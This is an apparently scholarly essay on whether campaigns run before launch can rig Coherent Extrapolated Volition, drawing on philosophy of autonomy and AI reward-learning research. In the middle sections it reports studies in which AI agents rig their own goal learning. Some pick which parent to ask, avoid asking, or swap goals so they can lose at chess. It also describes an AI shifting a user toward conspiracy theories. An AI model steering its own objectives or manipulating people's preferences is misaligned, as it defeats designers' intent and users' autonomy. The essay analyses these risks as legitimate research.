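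But an AI could know about a bias without knowing how to undo it. Ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders, and twenty in about 2.4 billion billion. The AI might be able to try a useful sample of these orders, but it would still need a rule for combining the results. It could keep only the conclusions a person reaches in every order, which may be very few. It could instead take the conclusion she reaches most often, though that conclusion might be only slightly more common than others and might depend on which arguments were on the list. If the AI asks her which rule she prefers, her answer may also depend on what she has heard so far.

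There could also be more than one stable set of values. Each of the two listeners above could learn about order effects, review both arguments carefully and still hold the same view. The reply shows that people would want to correct for the order, but not that they would all end up with the same values.

Yudkowsky replied to Marcello that a friendly AI should act only where coherence exists. Another defender accepted that the process might be chaotic but denied that this was a disaster. He imagined a thousand copies of the AI researcher Paul Christiano living together comfortably and immortally, debating what the AI should do until a large supermajority agreed. Slightly different versions of this process might lead to very different futures, but he would be happy with one chosen at random, so long as someone carried out the procedure honestly. One of many possible answers can still be far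 better than an AI that fills the universe with paperclips.

This is a good defence of CEV against the charge that it has no unique answer, but it doesn't justify campaigning beforehand. The defender was willing to accept a random draw, and someone who spends ten years arranging for the process to start near the futures she prefers has biased the draw in her favour.

### Influence that cannot be aimed

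A process can be sensitive to its starting point without giving anyone control over the result. In Yudkowsky's example, a bird's chirp might change humanity's destiny, but nobody could use the chirp to bring about a particular destiny. If extrapolation were this chaotic, a campaign for wild animals might change the result enormously and still be as likely to harm the animals as to help them.

A persuader can steer the result only if the process settles into a few broad outcomes and she can tell which starting points lead to which. Suppose a person's concern for wild animals runs from 0 to 1, and reflection raises it to 1 if it starts above 0.4 and lowers it to 0 otherwise. A campaign that moves someone from 0.2 to 0.3, or from 0.6 to 0.9, doesn't change her final view. Moving her from 0.35 to 0.45 changes it from 0 to 1. The same campaign could therefore change the final views of a few people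 without affecting those of most.

Yudkowsky says extrapolation can both enlarge and remove differences. If you are unsure what kind of person you want to be, that decision may affect hundreds or millions of other decisions, and your whole future may depend on it. But if you are unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City, the choice may not matter, because a nicer version of you would predictably move to Australia. A campaign that changes a person's idea of who she should become is more like the first case, while one that changes her opinion on a narrow practical question is more like the second, since further thought would probably replace both the old opinion and the new one.

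CEV's safeguards work better against unpredictable results than against campaigns that steer the result. When the result is unpredictable, the AI finds a large spread and leaves the matter open. If each starting population leads predictably to its own conclusion, the AI finds very little spread, because it extrapolates only the population that exists. To detect that a campaign had made the difference, it would have to extrapolate other populations too and compare the results. Yudkowsky did suggest that a CEV might survey different initial dynamics to see whether one stood out as best, but he meant different procedures, not different histories of persuasion.

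How far the AI extrapolates matters too. People who begin with different values might converge eventually but still disagree after the equivalent of fifty years of reflection. The proposal gives positive instructions less force the harder they are for present people to understand, so the AI might act on the fifty-year version. A persuasion campaign could then affect the result even though everyone would have agreed in the end. One supporter of CEV worried about the opposite pattern, that people with moderately more time and intelligence would move in a consistent direction but people with vastly more would diverge. He suggested stopping at a moderate level, which would make sense only if agreement was greatest there.

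*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, which proposes an alternative to CEV, allows that a process of this kind might have a limit but finds the extrapolation too loosely defined. Because nobody has written down the procedure, neither side can prove that the starting point does or doesn't change the result.

### Philosophers on the fully informed self

Philosophers were arguing about a similar idea before Yudkowsky proposed CEV. According to full-information theories, what is good for you is roughly what you would want for yourself if you knew all the relevant facts. Critics of these theories were writing about one person's good, not AI or persuasion, but their objections apply to the individual extrapolations that CEV combines.

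David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) questions whether a fully informed version of a person could compare all the lives open to that person and reach a single verdict. Some facts about a life are facts about what it is like to live it, so the informed self would seem to need experience of each. If it lives them one after another, the earlier ones affect how it experiences the later ones. Someone who has already lived as a film director cannot find out what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community and know nothing else. Wiping its memory between lives would prevent this, but the informed self must eventually recall all the lives together and judge between them, and it is unclear which of its many perspectives it should judge from.

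Connie Rosati attacked an earlier step in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). She argued that your temperament, abilities and past affect what you notice and can appreciate, and that appreciating every possible life would require traits no single person can combine. Changing you enough to remove these limits may produce somebody else, whose wishes would need some further claim to authority over your life. Don Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) likewise casts doubt on whether a fully informed person would have one definite set of desires.

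CEV partly answers Sobel and Rosati. It doesn't require anyone to experience every possible life, and it measures how far an extrapolated self has moved from the present one, so an AI could stop well short of full information. But stopping short removes one of the main reasons to expect convergence, which was that people with all the facts would have nothing left to disagree about. It also preserves more of each person's existing character, including whatever a persuasion campaign has added to it.

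In his 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the choice of how to idealise a person. One could give her more facts, more time, more intelligence or better company, in different amounts and orders, and reasonable versions of this process may lead to different values. Her ideal self can't decide which version is right, because one must already have picked a version to know who her ideal self is. Carlsmith concludes that working out what to value may at some point involve choosing values as well as discovering them.

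In 2004, Yudkowsky similarly thought it quite unlikely that a grand unifying theory of morality was waiting for humanity to find it, so people would have to reach the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". This is the best point in the campaigner's favour. If there is no answer yet, she can't have hidden or corrupted one by arguing for her side, which is a normal way to take part in a decision. That doesn't entitle her to decide for everyone, and whether she has done so depends on how freely the others could answer her.

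Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* moves from the individual to humanity as a whole. Humans have similar bodies, genes and ways of learning, which makes them far more alike than a human and an arbitrary AI. But Carlsmith points out that nobody has shown humans are similar enough for their extrapolated values to agree. Two people who get along well today may both like health, friendship and good food. But if each turned their values into a complete system and reshaped the universe to suit it, they might find each other's universes nearly worthless.

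### A forecast of moral convergence

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse take up the larger question of whether a future society would come to aim at what is truly good. For that to happen through convergence alone, most people would have to reach the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is unlikely.

Their argument doesn't assume that morality is subjective. If there are objective moral facts, people may fail to discover them, or may discover them and not care enough to act. If there are none, it is harder to see why people who begin with different attitudes should finish with the same ones, however carefully they reflect. Present agreement is weak evidence that they would, because many moral views recommend the same things while resources and technology are limited. Almost everyone has a reason to want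 less disease and poverty, whatever they ultimately value. People who could make nearly anything would have to decide what to make, and their differences would then show.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in compromise. People who care about different things can trade, each giving up what matters less to them for what matters more. A minority with the right values might then get much of what it wants without persuading everyone, although threats between groups could destroy a large part of the gains.

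They were forecasting what real people would do, whereas CEV could give people missing facts and much more time, which are better conditions than real people are likely to get. That answers the worry about ignorance but does little about people who are fully informed and still want different things. If extrapolated people bargain, a campaigner needs only enough people who care strongly about wild animals and would give up something else in return, even if wild animals aren't everyone's chief concern.

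### Persuasion as insurance

A campaigner may answer that she should campaign because she doesn't know whether extrapolation converges. If it does, she has lost some time and money, but if it doesn't, she may have prevented a terrible result.

Campaigning can be worthwhile for her even if she is fairly sure that it is redundant. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance of convergence and, if convergence fails, a 1 in 1,000 chance that her campaign tips the result her way. Her chance of making the difference is then 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. With trillions of animals at stake for a very long time, that could justify a lot of effort, unless her campaign is about as likely to tip the result the other way.

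Campaigning beforehand as insurance against an unwelcome result is prudent, but that does not answer the charge of cheating, because the campaign helps the campaigner only if it overturns the result the extrapolation would otherwise have reached. Ordinary insurance compensates one person for a loss, whereas the campaign protects her by changing the outcome for everybody, including those who would have reflected carefully and disagreed.

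The insurance argument would also justify excluding people with repugnant values from the extrapolation, which few supporters of CEV accept. Some people have argued for this on the same grounds. They say that if the result doesn't depend on who is included, nothing is lost by extrapolating fewer people, and if it does, excluding people whose values you dislike will improve it. Anyone who rejects this reasoning for excluding people needs a further reason to accept it for persuading them. One such reason is that people can refuse an argument, but that has nothing to do with uncertainty about convergence.

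Insurance is easier to defend when the risk is that the extrapolation will work badly. The AI might extrapolate too little, or fail to correct for the order in which people heard the arguments. A campaigner worried about this could teach people how order effects work, or persuade them to hear opponents out before making up their minds. She would still be influencing the starting population, and would change the result if people with these habits reached different conclusions. But she wouldn't need to know what those conclusions would be, and someone who disagreed with her about wild animals would have the same reason to help.

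## A formal model of rigging, with a worked example

Whether a campaign rigs CEV depends on how the result with the campaign compares to the result without it. Let S be the starting population and F the extrapolation procedure. F(S) is a probability distribution over outcomes, because the procedure may involve chance, for example through the AI's random starting numbers. F(S) might give a 70% chance that the AI acts to reduce wild-animal suffering and a 30% chance that it leaves nature alone.

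Early persuasion changes S but not F. Let S₀ be the population on launch day if nobody had campaigned, and S₁ the population on launch day after the campaign. The campaign influences the result if F(S₁) ≠ F(S₀). S₀ differs from the population at the start of the campaign, because ten years of births, deaths and ordinary conversation would have changed it anyway.

Computer scientists have studied a closely related problem, in which an AI interferes with the process that teaches it its own goal.

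### A child who knows which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an AI agent that learns its goal while pursuing it. The goal is a reward function, which scores each way things could turn out. If some goals are easier to achieve than others, the agent can get a higher score by steering its learning towards an easy one.

The running example is a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor, asks one parent, and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career, so a child who learns to want it scores 10, while one who learns to want medicine scores 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child learns nothing by asking and picks a career by picking which parent to ask.

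Armstrong and colleagues describe a learning process, ρ, by the probability P(R | h, ρ) that the agent ends up with reward function R after a history h, the full list of its actions and observations. An environment, μ, fully specifies how the world responds to each action. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, but starts with a set of probabilities, ξ, for the possible ones.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if some rule η links environments to reward functions in such a way that, for every R and h,

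P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

On the right-hand side, the history matters only as evidence about μ. The world determines which goal is correct, or how likely each is to be correct, and the agent can only learn more about what sort of world it is in.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent can't change which goal it should expect to learn. Let e(h) be the average of the possible reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities, and let a policy, π, be a rule for choosing actions. The process is unriggable if the sum

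Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) × e(h)

is the same for every policy, and if this remains true from any point the agent may have reached. When there are only two possible goals, the condition means that nothing the agent does can change its chance of ending up with either one. A process that fails the condition is riggable.

Whether the child's process meets these definitions depends on what the parents would say. If the parents always agree, and the child doesn't know which career they would name, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable.

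If each parent's answer is a separate coin flip, the process is unriggable, because the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But it isn't uninfluenceable. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, and a child who asks the father becomes certain of medicine. If the process were uninfluenceable, both careers would have to be correct with probability 1, which is impossible. So in that world the child's choice of parent, rather than any earlier fact, determines which career is correct.

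### What an unriggable process still allows

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because if the correct goal depends only on the world, no policy can shift the goal that the agent expects to learn. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of environments can be made large enough, then for any unriggable process one can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same best behaviour.

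The construction can produce strange goals. With the two coin flips, if both parents would say "banker", the correct reward function becomes one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's. If the parents would disagree, it becomes half the banker's plus half the doctor's. A child who hears "banker" from one parent thinks these two cases are equally likely, and the two reward functions average to the banker's.

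This equivalence concerns averages, which can hide changes in individual cases. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is normally for its own side to win. Before the flip, the agent can swap the goals so that it will want the other side to win. The swap leaves the chance of each goal at one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing a chess game on purpose is far easier than winning one, so the agent makes the swap and then plays to lose, which is the reverse of what its designers wanted.

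A riggable process can also make an agent's best policy worse than some alternative by every goal the agent might learn. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career follows. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from asking the father. Yet whether judged as a banker or as a doctor, the child would have scored a point more by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions produces this defect. An unriggable process never has it.

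They also trained simple agents on a small grid containing the two parents, a pile of money for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor, with a penalty of 0.1 points per move. They trained comparison agents for which the correct career was whatever the mother would say. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father was certain to say "doctor", the comparison agent went straight to the money and scored 9.9. The riggable agent first walked to the mother to get an answer it could already predict, and scored 9.5.

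When both parents were sure to say "doctor", the riggable agent avoided asking them. Its goal remained an even mixture of banking and medicine until it asked, so it could take the money and credit itself with 4.9 points. Either parent would have given it the doctor's standard, by which it scored −0.1. Campaigners could rig the outcome in a similar way by keeping an argument from people until launch day, if the AI would not present the argument to them itself.

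### From a learner to a campaigner

We can apply Armstrong and colleagues' definitions to CEV by treating the population on launch day as the agent's history and the campaigners' behaviour as its policy, though they were not writing about CEV or persuasion. CEV is then uninfluenceable if facts that no campaigner can change determine its output, and the population serves only as evidence about those facts. This would be true if the AI used only the common design of human minds and ignored what particular people value. CEV is unriggable if the probability of each outcome is the same whatever campaigners do.

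The campaigner's motives differ from the agent's. The agent rigs its lessons because it will score itself by whatever goal it learns, and the child objects to medicine only because it is hard. A campaigner already has a goal and wants the AI to adopt that goal even if it is hard to achieve, so the theorem about waste doesn't directly apply to her. An expensive campaign that succeeds may be well worthwhile by her values, even if nobody else would agree.

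The child also chooses between answers that the parents would have given anyway, whereas a campaigner changes what people would answer, like a child who spends ten years talking the father into favouring banking. One could still treat this as finding out facts, since a complete description of the father would include how he responds to ten years of talk. An AI that knew how each person would respond to every argument, in every order, would not depend on which arguments the campaigner had selected. But a campaign can also change how people respond to arguments, for instance by teaching them to distrust scientists, and the AI would then measure dispositions that the campaign had created.

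Armstrong and colleagues suggest a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, and illustrate it with an envelope. If you tell an AI to pursue the goal that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can't affect that goal. If you tell it to pursue whatever goal the envelope contains in an hour's time, it can write the goal itself. But you could instead tell it to pursue the goal that the envelope would have contained in an hour's time if you had never switched the AI on. It can still write its own message, but that won't change the goal it was told to pursue.

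CEV as Yudkowsky described it is like the envelope that is still open for another hour, and campaigners can write in it. A designer could close it by choosing an earlier reference date, or could have the AI work out S₀, the population as it would have been without the campaign, and extrapolate that population's volition.

Working out S₀ requires a default, meaning a description of what would have happened instead. On the grid, the mother's word counted as correct only because the default was that the agent walked to her. If the default had been a walk to the father, his word would have counted. For CEV, the default might be that nobody campaigns for wild animals, that nobody campaigns for anything, or that every side gets an equal hearing. These defaults could lead to different populations and different results. The remedy therefore stops campaigners from influencing the result but gives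 influence to whoever chooses the default.

Protection from rigging also conflicts with Yudkowsky's plan to let extrapolated humanity replace the initial dynamic. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if humans can modify it while it runs, so the designers of an unriggable one must decide a great deal in advance.

### One hundred people

This example is invented, and its voting rule is much cruder than the one in CEV. There are 100 people and two options: the AI leaves wild animals alone (A) or reduces their suffering (B). Now, 40 people favour B and 60 favour A. Of those 60, 30 favour A only because they wrongly believe that most wild animals live to adulthood. The other 30 know the facts and value untouched nature for its own sake. The AI acts on B if at least 75 people favour it after extrapolation.

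With no campaign, the AI corrects the factual error, and 40 + 30 = 70 people favour B. This is five fewer than the AI needs to act, so it doesn't. The table compares this with three campaigns.

| Before launch | Favour B at launch | Favour B after extrapolation | Does the AI act on B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody campaigns | 40 | 70 | No |
| A campaigner tells the mistaken 30 the fact | 70 | 70 | No |
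| She wins over 10 of the other 30 with a forged film, and the AI corrects the deception | 50 | 70 | No |
| She converts 10 of the other 30 by means that extrapolation neither repeats nor corrects | 50 | 80 | Yes |

Suppose the successful campaign leads the ten to join a friendly group of animal advocates, and they gradually come to feel as its members do. The AI finds no false belief to correct, and the ten are glad of the change. If they had not joined the group, the AI would not have simulated their joining it. Their new concern therefore survives extrapolation, and they would not have had it without joining.

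An opinion poll on launch day would be a poor guide to which campaign affected the result. Telling people the fact changes 30 people's answers in the poll but has no effect on the result. The successful campaign changes only ten people's answers, and five would have been enough.

Suppose instead that the ten changed their minds because of an argument, and that the AI would have put the same argument to them with the same effect. The figure would then have been 80 even without a campaign, and the AI would have acted on B anyway. The campaigner may have said the same things to the same people in both versions, so whether she changed the result depends on what the AI would have done without her.

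If we are uncertain what the AI would have done, the effect is a matter of degree. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI would put the argument to the ten. Then F(S₀) gives B a probability of 0.2 and F(S₁) gives it 1, so the campaign has raised the probability of B by 0.8.

### The changed-output test

The example suggests judging any pre-CEV campaign by whether it changes the output or only when people reach the same view. Telling the 30 people the fact ten years early changes only the timing. A campaign that changes only the timing doesn't rig the result, but it isn't needed to secure it either. It may still be worth running, because people who learn the fact early may treat animals better in the meantime, and because CEV may never be built.

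We have to apply the test separately to each way the world might be, as the chess example shows. Suppose research will soon show either that reducing wild-animal suffering is practicable or that any attempt would backfire, with equal probability. Without a campaign, people would accept the research, and the AI would act on B only if it was practicable. Now suppose a campaign teaches people to believe the opposite of whatever ecologists report, and the AI fails to undo this. The overall chance that the AI acts on B is still one half, but it now intervenes in exactly the cases where doing so will backfire. If we compared only the overall chances, we would conclude that the campaign had made no difference.

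The test is also hard to carry out. The AI can only estimate S₀, and the campaigner must decide what to do years before launch, when she can't predict either population well.

### When an AI can change what people want

Later formal work deals with AI systems that influence the people they serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, represent a person by a cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including beliefs, preferences and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ. To decide whether the AI has influenced someone, Carroll and colleagues compare the path that θ takes with the path it would have taken if the AI had done nothing. A policy π influences the person if

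P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | the AI does nothing)

This definition is broader than the changed-output test because it compares whole paths, not just their ends. If the AI told the 30 mistaken people the fact early, their beliefs would change sooner than they otherwise would. That counts as influence under this definition, even though the extrapolation's output is the same.

Carroll and colleagues class CEV among the methods that choose one cognitive state, θ\*, as the correct one and judge everything by it, and they warn that this choice is itself a moral decision. They also doubt that real people could ever reach the idealised states Yudkowsky had in mind, which would mean that nobody can check the AI's estimate by putting a person in such a state and asking. In their account θ\* stays fixed while the AI acts, but early persuasion could change θ\* itself, because the AI would work it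 out from people whom a campaign has already changed.

The 100-person example relies on a distinction between changing a belief and changing a value. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to say that someone's reward function had changed when only their beliefs about the world had, and mention that everything could be judged by correct beliefs. But they expect beliefs and values to be very hard to separate in practice. Someone may love untouched nature partly because of a belief about how ecosystems work, and it may be unclear whether they would still love it if that belief turned out to be wrong.

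Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, track beliefs and preferences separately and propose different limits for each. They say an AI should not increase the factual errors that shape people's preferences, and may reduce them where the evidence is reliable. This rule covers factual errors but not moral disagreement. If it were applied to a human campaigner, it would allow her to correct the 30 mistaken people but would give no guidance about the ten converts.

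Kanwal and Tran would limit how far and how fast an AI may move people's preferences away from a baseline. They don't prescribe a single baseline. It might be minimal intervention in some settings and the effect of a human tutor in education. The campaigner has moved ten people a long way if the baseline is minimal intervention, but she may hardly have moved them at all if it is a society in which everyone regularly hears from animal advocates.

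### Influence without wrongdoing

If the output changes, the campaign influenced it, but this doesn't show that the campaigner did anything wrong. Suppose an epidemic threatens ten of the people who value untouched nature. If they die, 70 of the remaining 90 people, or about 78%, will favour B after extrapolation. The AI will then act on B if its threshold is 75% of the population rather than 75 people. A nurse who saves all ten therefore changes the output from B to A, but nobody would accuse her of cheating.

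The technical meaning of "riggable" is similarly broad. An ordinary election is riggable as Armstrong and colleagues define the term, because candidates can change the expected winner by making speeches. The definition suits a process meant to discover something already settled, such as what the mother would say. It is less clear that being riggable is a fault in a process through which people partly make up their minds.

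Carroll and colleagues use two examples to make the difficulty precise. In one, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now would never want this, but once converted he would always want it. In the other, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once energised she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. Carroll and colleagues give both cases the same states, actions, transitions and scores, so the cases are mathematically identical. Yet many people would object to converting Bob and approve of nudging Diana.

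The changed-output test also uses only this kind of structural information. It checks whether F(S₁) differs from F(S₀), and a campaign can produce the same difference whether it treats people as the AI treats Bob or as the AI treats Diana.

Asking the converts whether they approve doesn't separate the cases either. Kanwal and Tran propose that people should endorse, from their final point of view, what an AI has done to them, but the converted Bob and the energised Diana would both endorse it. This may be one reason to combine such a rule with a separate limit on influence, as Kanwal and Tran do.

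Carroll and colleagues consider a much stricter standard, under which an AI may act only if every version of the person, converted and unconverted, would rate the outcome at least as highly as the outcome of doing nothing. This protects Bob but rules out nudging Diana. It would also stop a campaigner from trying to change the mind of anyone who would rather keep their present values, however cruel. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge a related problem. Using non-intervention as the baseline helps to limit manipulation, but it is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence.

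Comparing outputs is therefore not enough to judge whether an influence is manipulative. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) argues that researchers evaluating robots that adapt to their users can't identify manipulation just by detecting influence. They must also ask whether the influence serves the user's own goals or the designer's.

A campaigner can also behave badly without changing the output. The woman with the forged film had no effect on what the AI did, because the AI corrected her deception. But she still lied to ten people, and she might have changed the result if the AI had been less careful.

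## Which earlier influences the extrapolation should count

Tomasik raises an objection to his own plans to make more people care about wild animals before the extrapolation is run. An AI able to extrapolate humanity's volition could presumably also notice such a campaign, and it would realise that he had tried to rig the system and try to cancel the effects.

He replies that anyone who tries to undo the influences behind people's opinions has "a heck of a lot of undoing to do". There are many Catholics partly because their religion discouraged birth control. Healthy people are over-represented because natural selection removed the sickly, and dinosaurs are under-represented because an asteroid killed them. If the AI leaves all these influences in place, it seems to have no principled reason to undo only the effects of his campaign.

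Tomasik also thinks the choice of minds to extrapolate is arbitrary. Designers who include only living humans leave out animals, the dead and people who might have been born, and wherever they draw the line, they are already putting their own values into the process. A commenter on the critique thought this went too far, because a procedure that leaves some things open can still rule out many outcomes.

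### The missing baseline

Tomasik is right that there is no population free of influence for the AI to go back to. If it removed everything that parents, schools, churches and advertisers had done to a person, there would be nobody left to consult. In the abstract of *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman likewise writes that no person is self-made and that our values come from many influences over our lives. But he doesn't treat all these influences as equal. He concludes that we need an account of autonomy, which would explain when people's values are their own and they govern themselves.

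Elections work in a similar way. No voter is free of influence, yet most countries have laws against forging ballots, buying votes and threatening people at polling stations. A court that finds forged ballots throws them out without first working out how people would have voted if nobody had ever influenced them.

The comparison is limited because election law deals mainly with tampering and bribery and leaves most persuasion alone, including much that is misleading. A court can also order a new vote, whereas an AI that discovered a deception would have to decide which wishes to attribute to the deceived people.

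Tomasik's examples also differ from his campaign because neither the discouragement of birth control nor the asteroid strike was meant to change what an AI would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) has a good example of why this can matter even if something was bound to influence people anyway. Jones is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. He can't excuse this by saying that some bumping was inevitable.

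The example shows that a campaigner can't defend deliberate influence by pointing to accidental influences, but it doesn't show that deliberate influence is always wrong. If Jones had discouraged his rival from taking the job by telling him true and relevant things about the employer, few people would object in the same way. Teachers and civil rights campaigners also change minds on purpose, so distinguishing their work from Jones's bump requires looking at the method as well as the intention.

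### Four policies for the wild-animal campaign

In the 100-person example, reducing wild-animal suffering has 70 supporters after extrapolation and needs 75. Ten more people come to support it because they join a friendly group of animal advocates. Whether the AI acts depends on how it counts those ten.

The AI could count people's views as they stand on launch day. It would still correct false beliefs, as it does in any extrapolation, but it would ignore how people came by their values. The ten converts would count, bringing the total to 80, and the AI would act. Under this policy nobody has to decide which influences were legitimate, and no convert learns that the AI has set aside her convictions. But the policy favours the groups with the most money and the fewest scruples, except where extrapolation undoes their persuasion. Every group would have a reason to campaign as hard as it could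 before launch.

The AI could instead extrapolate people as they were on an earlier date. If that date falls before the campaign, the total is 70 and the AI leaves nature alone. If the programmers announce in 2040 that the AI will use the population of 2050, campaigners have a deadline. Announcing in 2050 that it will use the population of 2040 keeps campaigners from aiming at the date, but it lets the programmers look back over the decade and choose the year that suits them. They could avoid this by choosing the year at random.

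Using an earlier date also excludes honest learning. The AI could supply any facts that people had learned since, but it might not reproduce what ten years of caring for a sick parent had taught someone to value. The extrapolation would also include people who had since died and leave out those born after the date. Tomasik expected his movement to have 50 to 100 years, so to exclude all of its influence, the AI would have to go back a lifetime, to a population that other movements had shaped.

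If the AI discounted influences by their method, it would trace how each person came by a view and give less weight to views that arose in illegitimate ways, so only honest campaigns would keep their full effect. For the ten converts, the result would depend on whether making friends is an acceptable way to acquire a value. Real histories usually mix legitimate and illegitimate influences. A convert may have read an accurate leaflet, watched a forged film and married an activist, and the AI would have to estimate what she would think if she hadn't seen the film but everything else had stayed the same. The AI would need a default for that estimate, but a much narrower one than it would need to reconstruct a whole population without the campaign.

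This policy could also backfire. If the AI discarded all concern for wild animals in anyone a dishonest campaign had reached, the campaigner's opponents could circulate forged films on her behalf to get it discarded. To prevent this, the AI should remove only the concern that wouldn't exist without the deception.

Finally, the AI could count an earlier influence only if the people it changed would, on reflection, want it to count. The LessWrong essay *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* quotes a line from Yudkowsky's definition of CEV, in which the AI takes people's wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". The AI would predict whether each convert, once she knew how she had come to care about wild animals, would want that concern to count. If at least five of the ten would, the total reaches 75 and the AI acts.

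This policy stays closest to the 2004 proposal, but it has the same weakness as letting Fred decide which of his desires count, since the converts would judge the campaign with minds it had changed. Philosophers who define autonomy by a person's approval of her own desires have the same difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), oppression or manipulation may taint people's reflective judgements as much as the desires they are judging. Testing those judgements by further reflection only produces more judgements to test. Defenders usually stop this regress by requiring, for example, that the reflection be free of distorting factors or have an adequate history. An AI that adopted such requirements would again be judging influences by their method.

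The extrapolation would also need a rule about whose wishes decide which influences count. If each person decides for herself, a convert can choose to count the views the campaign gave her. If the whole group decides for everyone, the other 90 people could vote to ignore the ten.

### Whether the person would have resisted

Christman's account of autonomy offers a way to judge methods. He wasn't writing about AI, but his question, whether a desire is really a person's own, is the one that an AI would need to answer about a convert. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three original conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

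1. she didn't resist its development when she was paying attention to that process, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention;
2. her lack of resistance didn't (or wouldn't) come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection;
3. her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Suppose Maria is one of the ten converts. She went to the group's dinners for the company, and two years later she felt about wild animals as her friends did. Suppose also that someone had told her in the first month that she was changing her views to fit in. Her concern passes the test if she would have shrugged and kept going, but fails if she would have been alarmed and stayed at home. If she would have kept going only because she was too frightened of loneliness to think clearly, her lack of resistance doesn't help her pass.

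"Resist" must mean objecting to the process, not merely to the conclusion. A hunter might argue with the campaigner for three years, lose every argument and finally give in. He would have resisted the new view strongly, but it would be perverse to discount his conversion while counting Maria's.

Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, extended the test from desires to values and character traits, and conceded two problems with it. One is that irrelevant accidents could affect what a person would have done. Maria might have resisted only if she had quarrelled with a friend in the group that day. An AI could model many possible days and find that she resists on, say, 30% of them, but somebody would still have to decide what percentage is too high.

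The other problem is that people's judgment of a trait may differ from their judgment of how they acquired it. In Christman's example, someone loves being able to play the piano but hates the techniques his teacher used. A convert might likewise be grateful for her concern for animals but furious about the methods that produced it.

Mele objected that a desire can begin freely and later stop being free. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, describes Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to become addicted to heroin to study the experience. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and tries to give up her desire for the drug, but can't. She chose the process that formed the desire, but she no longer governs herself with respect to it. Someone who freely joins a movement and later can't stop sharing its fears, though she thinks she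 should, is in a similar position. CEV's condition about being "more the people we wished we were" already gives some protection in such cases.

Christman later changed his test. *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) quotes the 2009 version, which applies to a person's basic values and commitments. The test requires that she can act effectively on a value and reflect critically on it. It also requires that she would not feel alienated from the value if she reflected at length, without distortion, on how she came to hold it. She is alienated from a value if she feels and judges that she can't keep it as part of an acceptable story of her own life.

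Quante objects that "alienated" can mean mildly or deeply alienated. If only deep alienation disqualifies a value, the test is very weak, because it rules out little more than a breakdown in someone's sense of who she is. If any reservation disqualifies a value, the test is as demanding as the accounts Christman wanted to replace. Many ordinary commitments would then fail, since most people have mixed feelings about something their parents taught them. An AI could avoid a sharp line by giving a value less weight the more alienated the person would be, though the programmers would then have to choose the scale.

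For early persuasion, the most important difference between the versions is that the original depends on what people would want before the campaign changes them, while the later one depends on what they would want afterwards. Bob the conspiracy theorist and Diana, whom an AI nudges to exercise, would both have objected to their changes beforehand but approve of them afterwards. The original version therefore seems to rule out both changes. The later version may allow both, unless Bob's conspiracy theories count as distorting his reflection.

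Weimer makes a related objection with "psychological twins", who have the same beliefs, desires and abilities. One acquired them by growing up normally, while the other had them implanted by brainwashers against her will. Most people would say that only the first has made her values her own. Weimer argues that Christman's later test will have trouble telling them apart, because each twin's present mind determines how she would respond. Christman could answer that the twins would be reflecting on different histories, and that most people would recoil from the brainwashing. But thorough brainwashers could have implanted approval of brainwashing too.

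Ordinary people might also fail to reflect as such tests require. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman considers the problem that this view of autonomy appears to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. CEV is less exposed to this problem, since an AI that models Maria's mind in detail could show her simulated self when and why her feelings changed.

### What makes an influence manipulative

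One can also judge the campaigner's method directly. Reason-giving influence offers a person evidence or arguments that she can assess and reject, while bypassing influence uses deception, pressure or her biases and so doesn't depend on her assessment of reasons. Philosophers generally accept that rational persuasion differs from manipulation, but they disagree about what the difference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation sorts most of their accounts into three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

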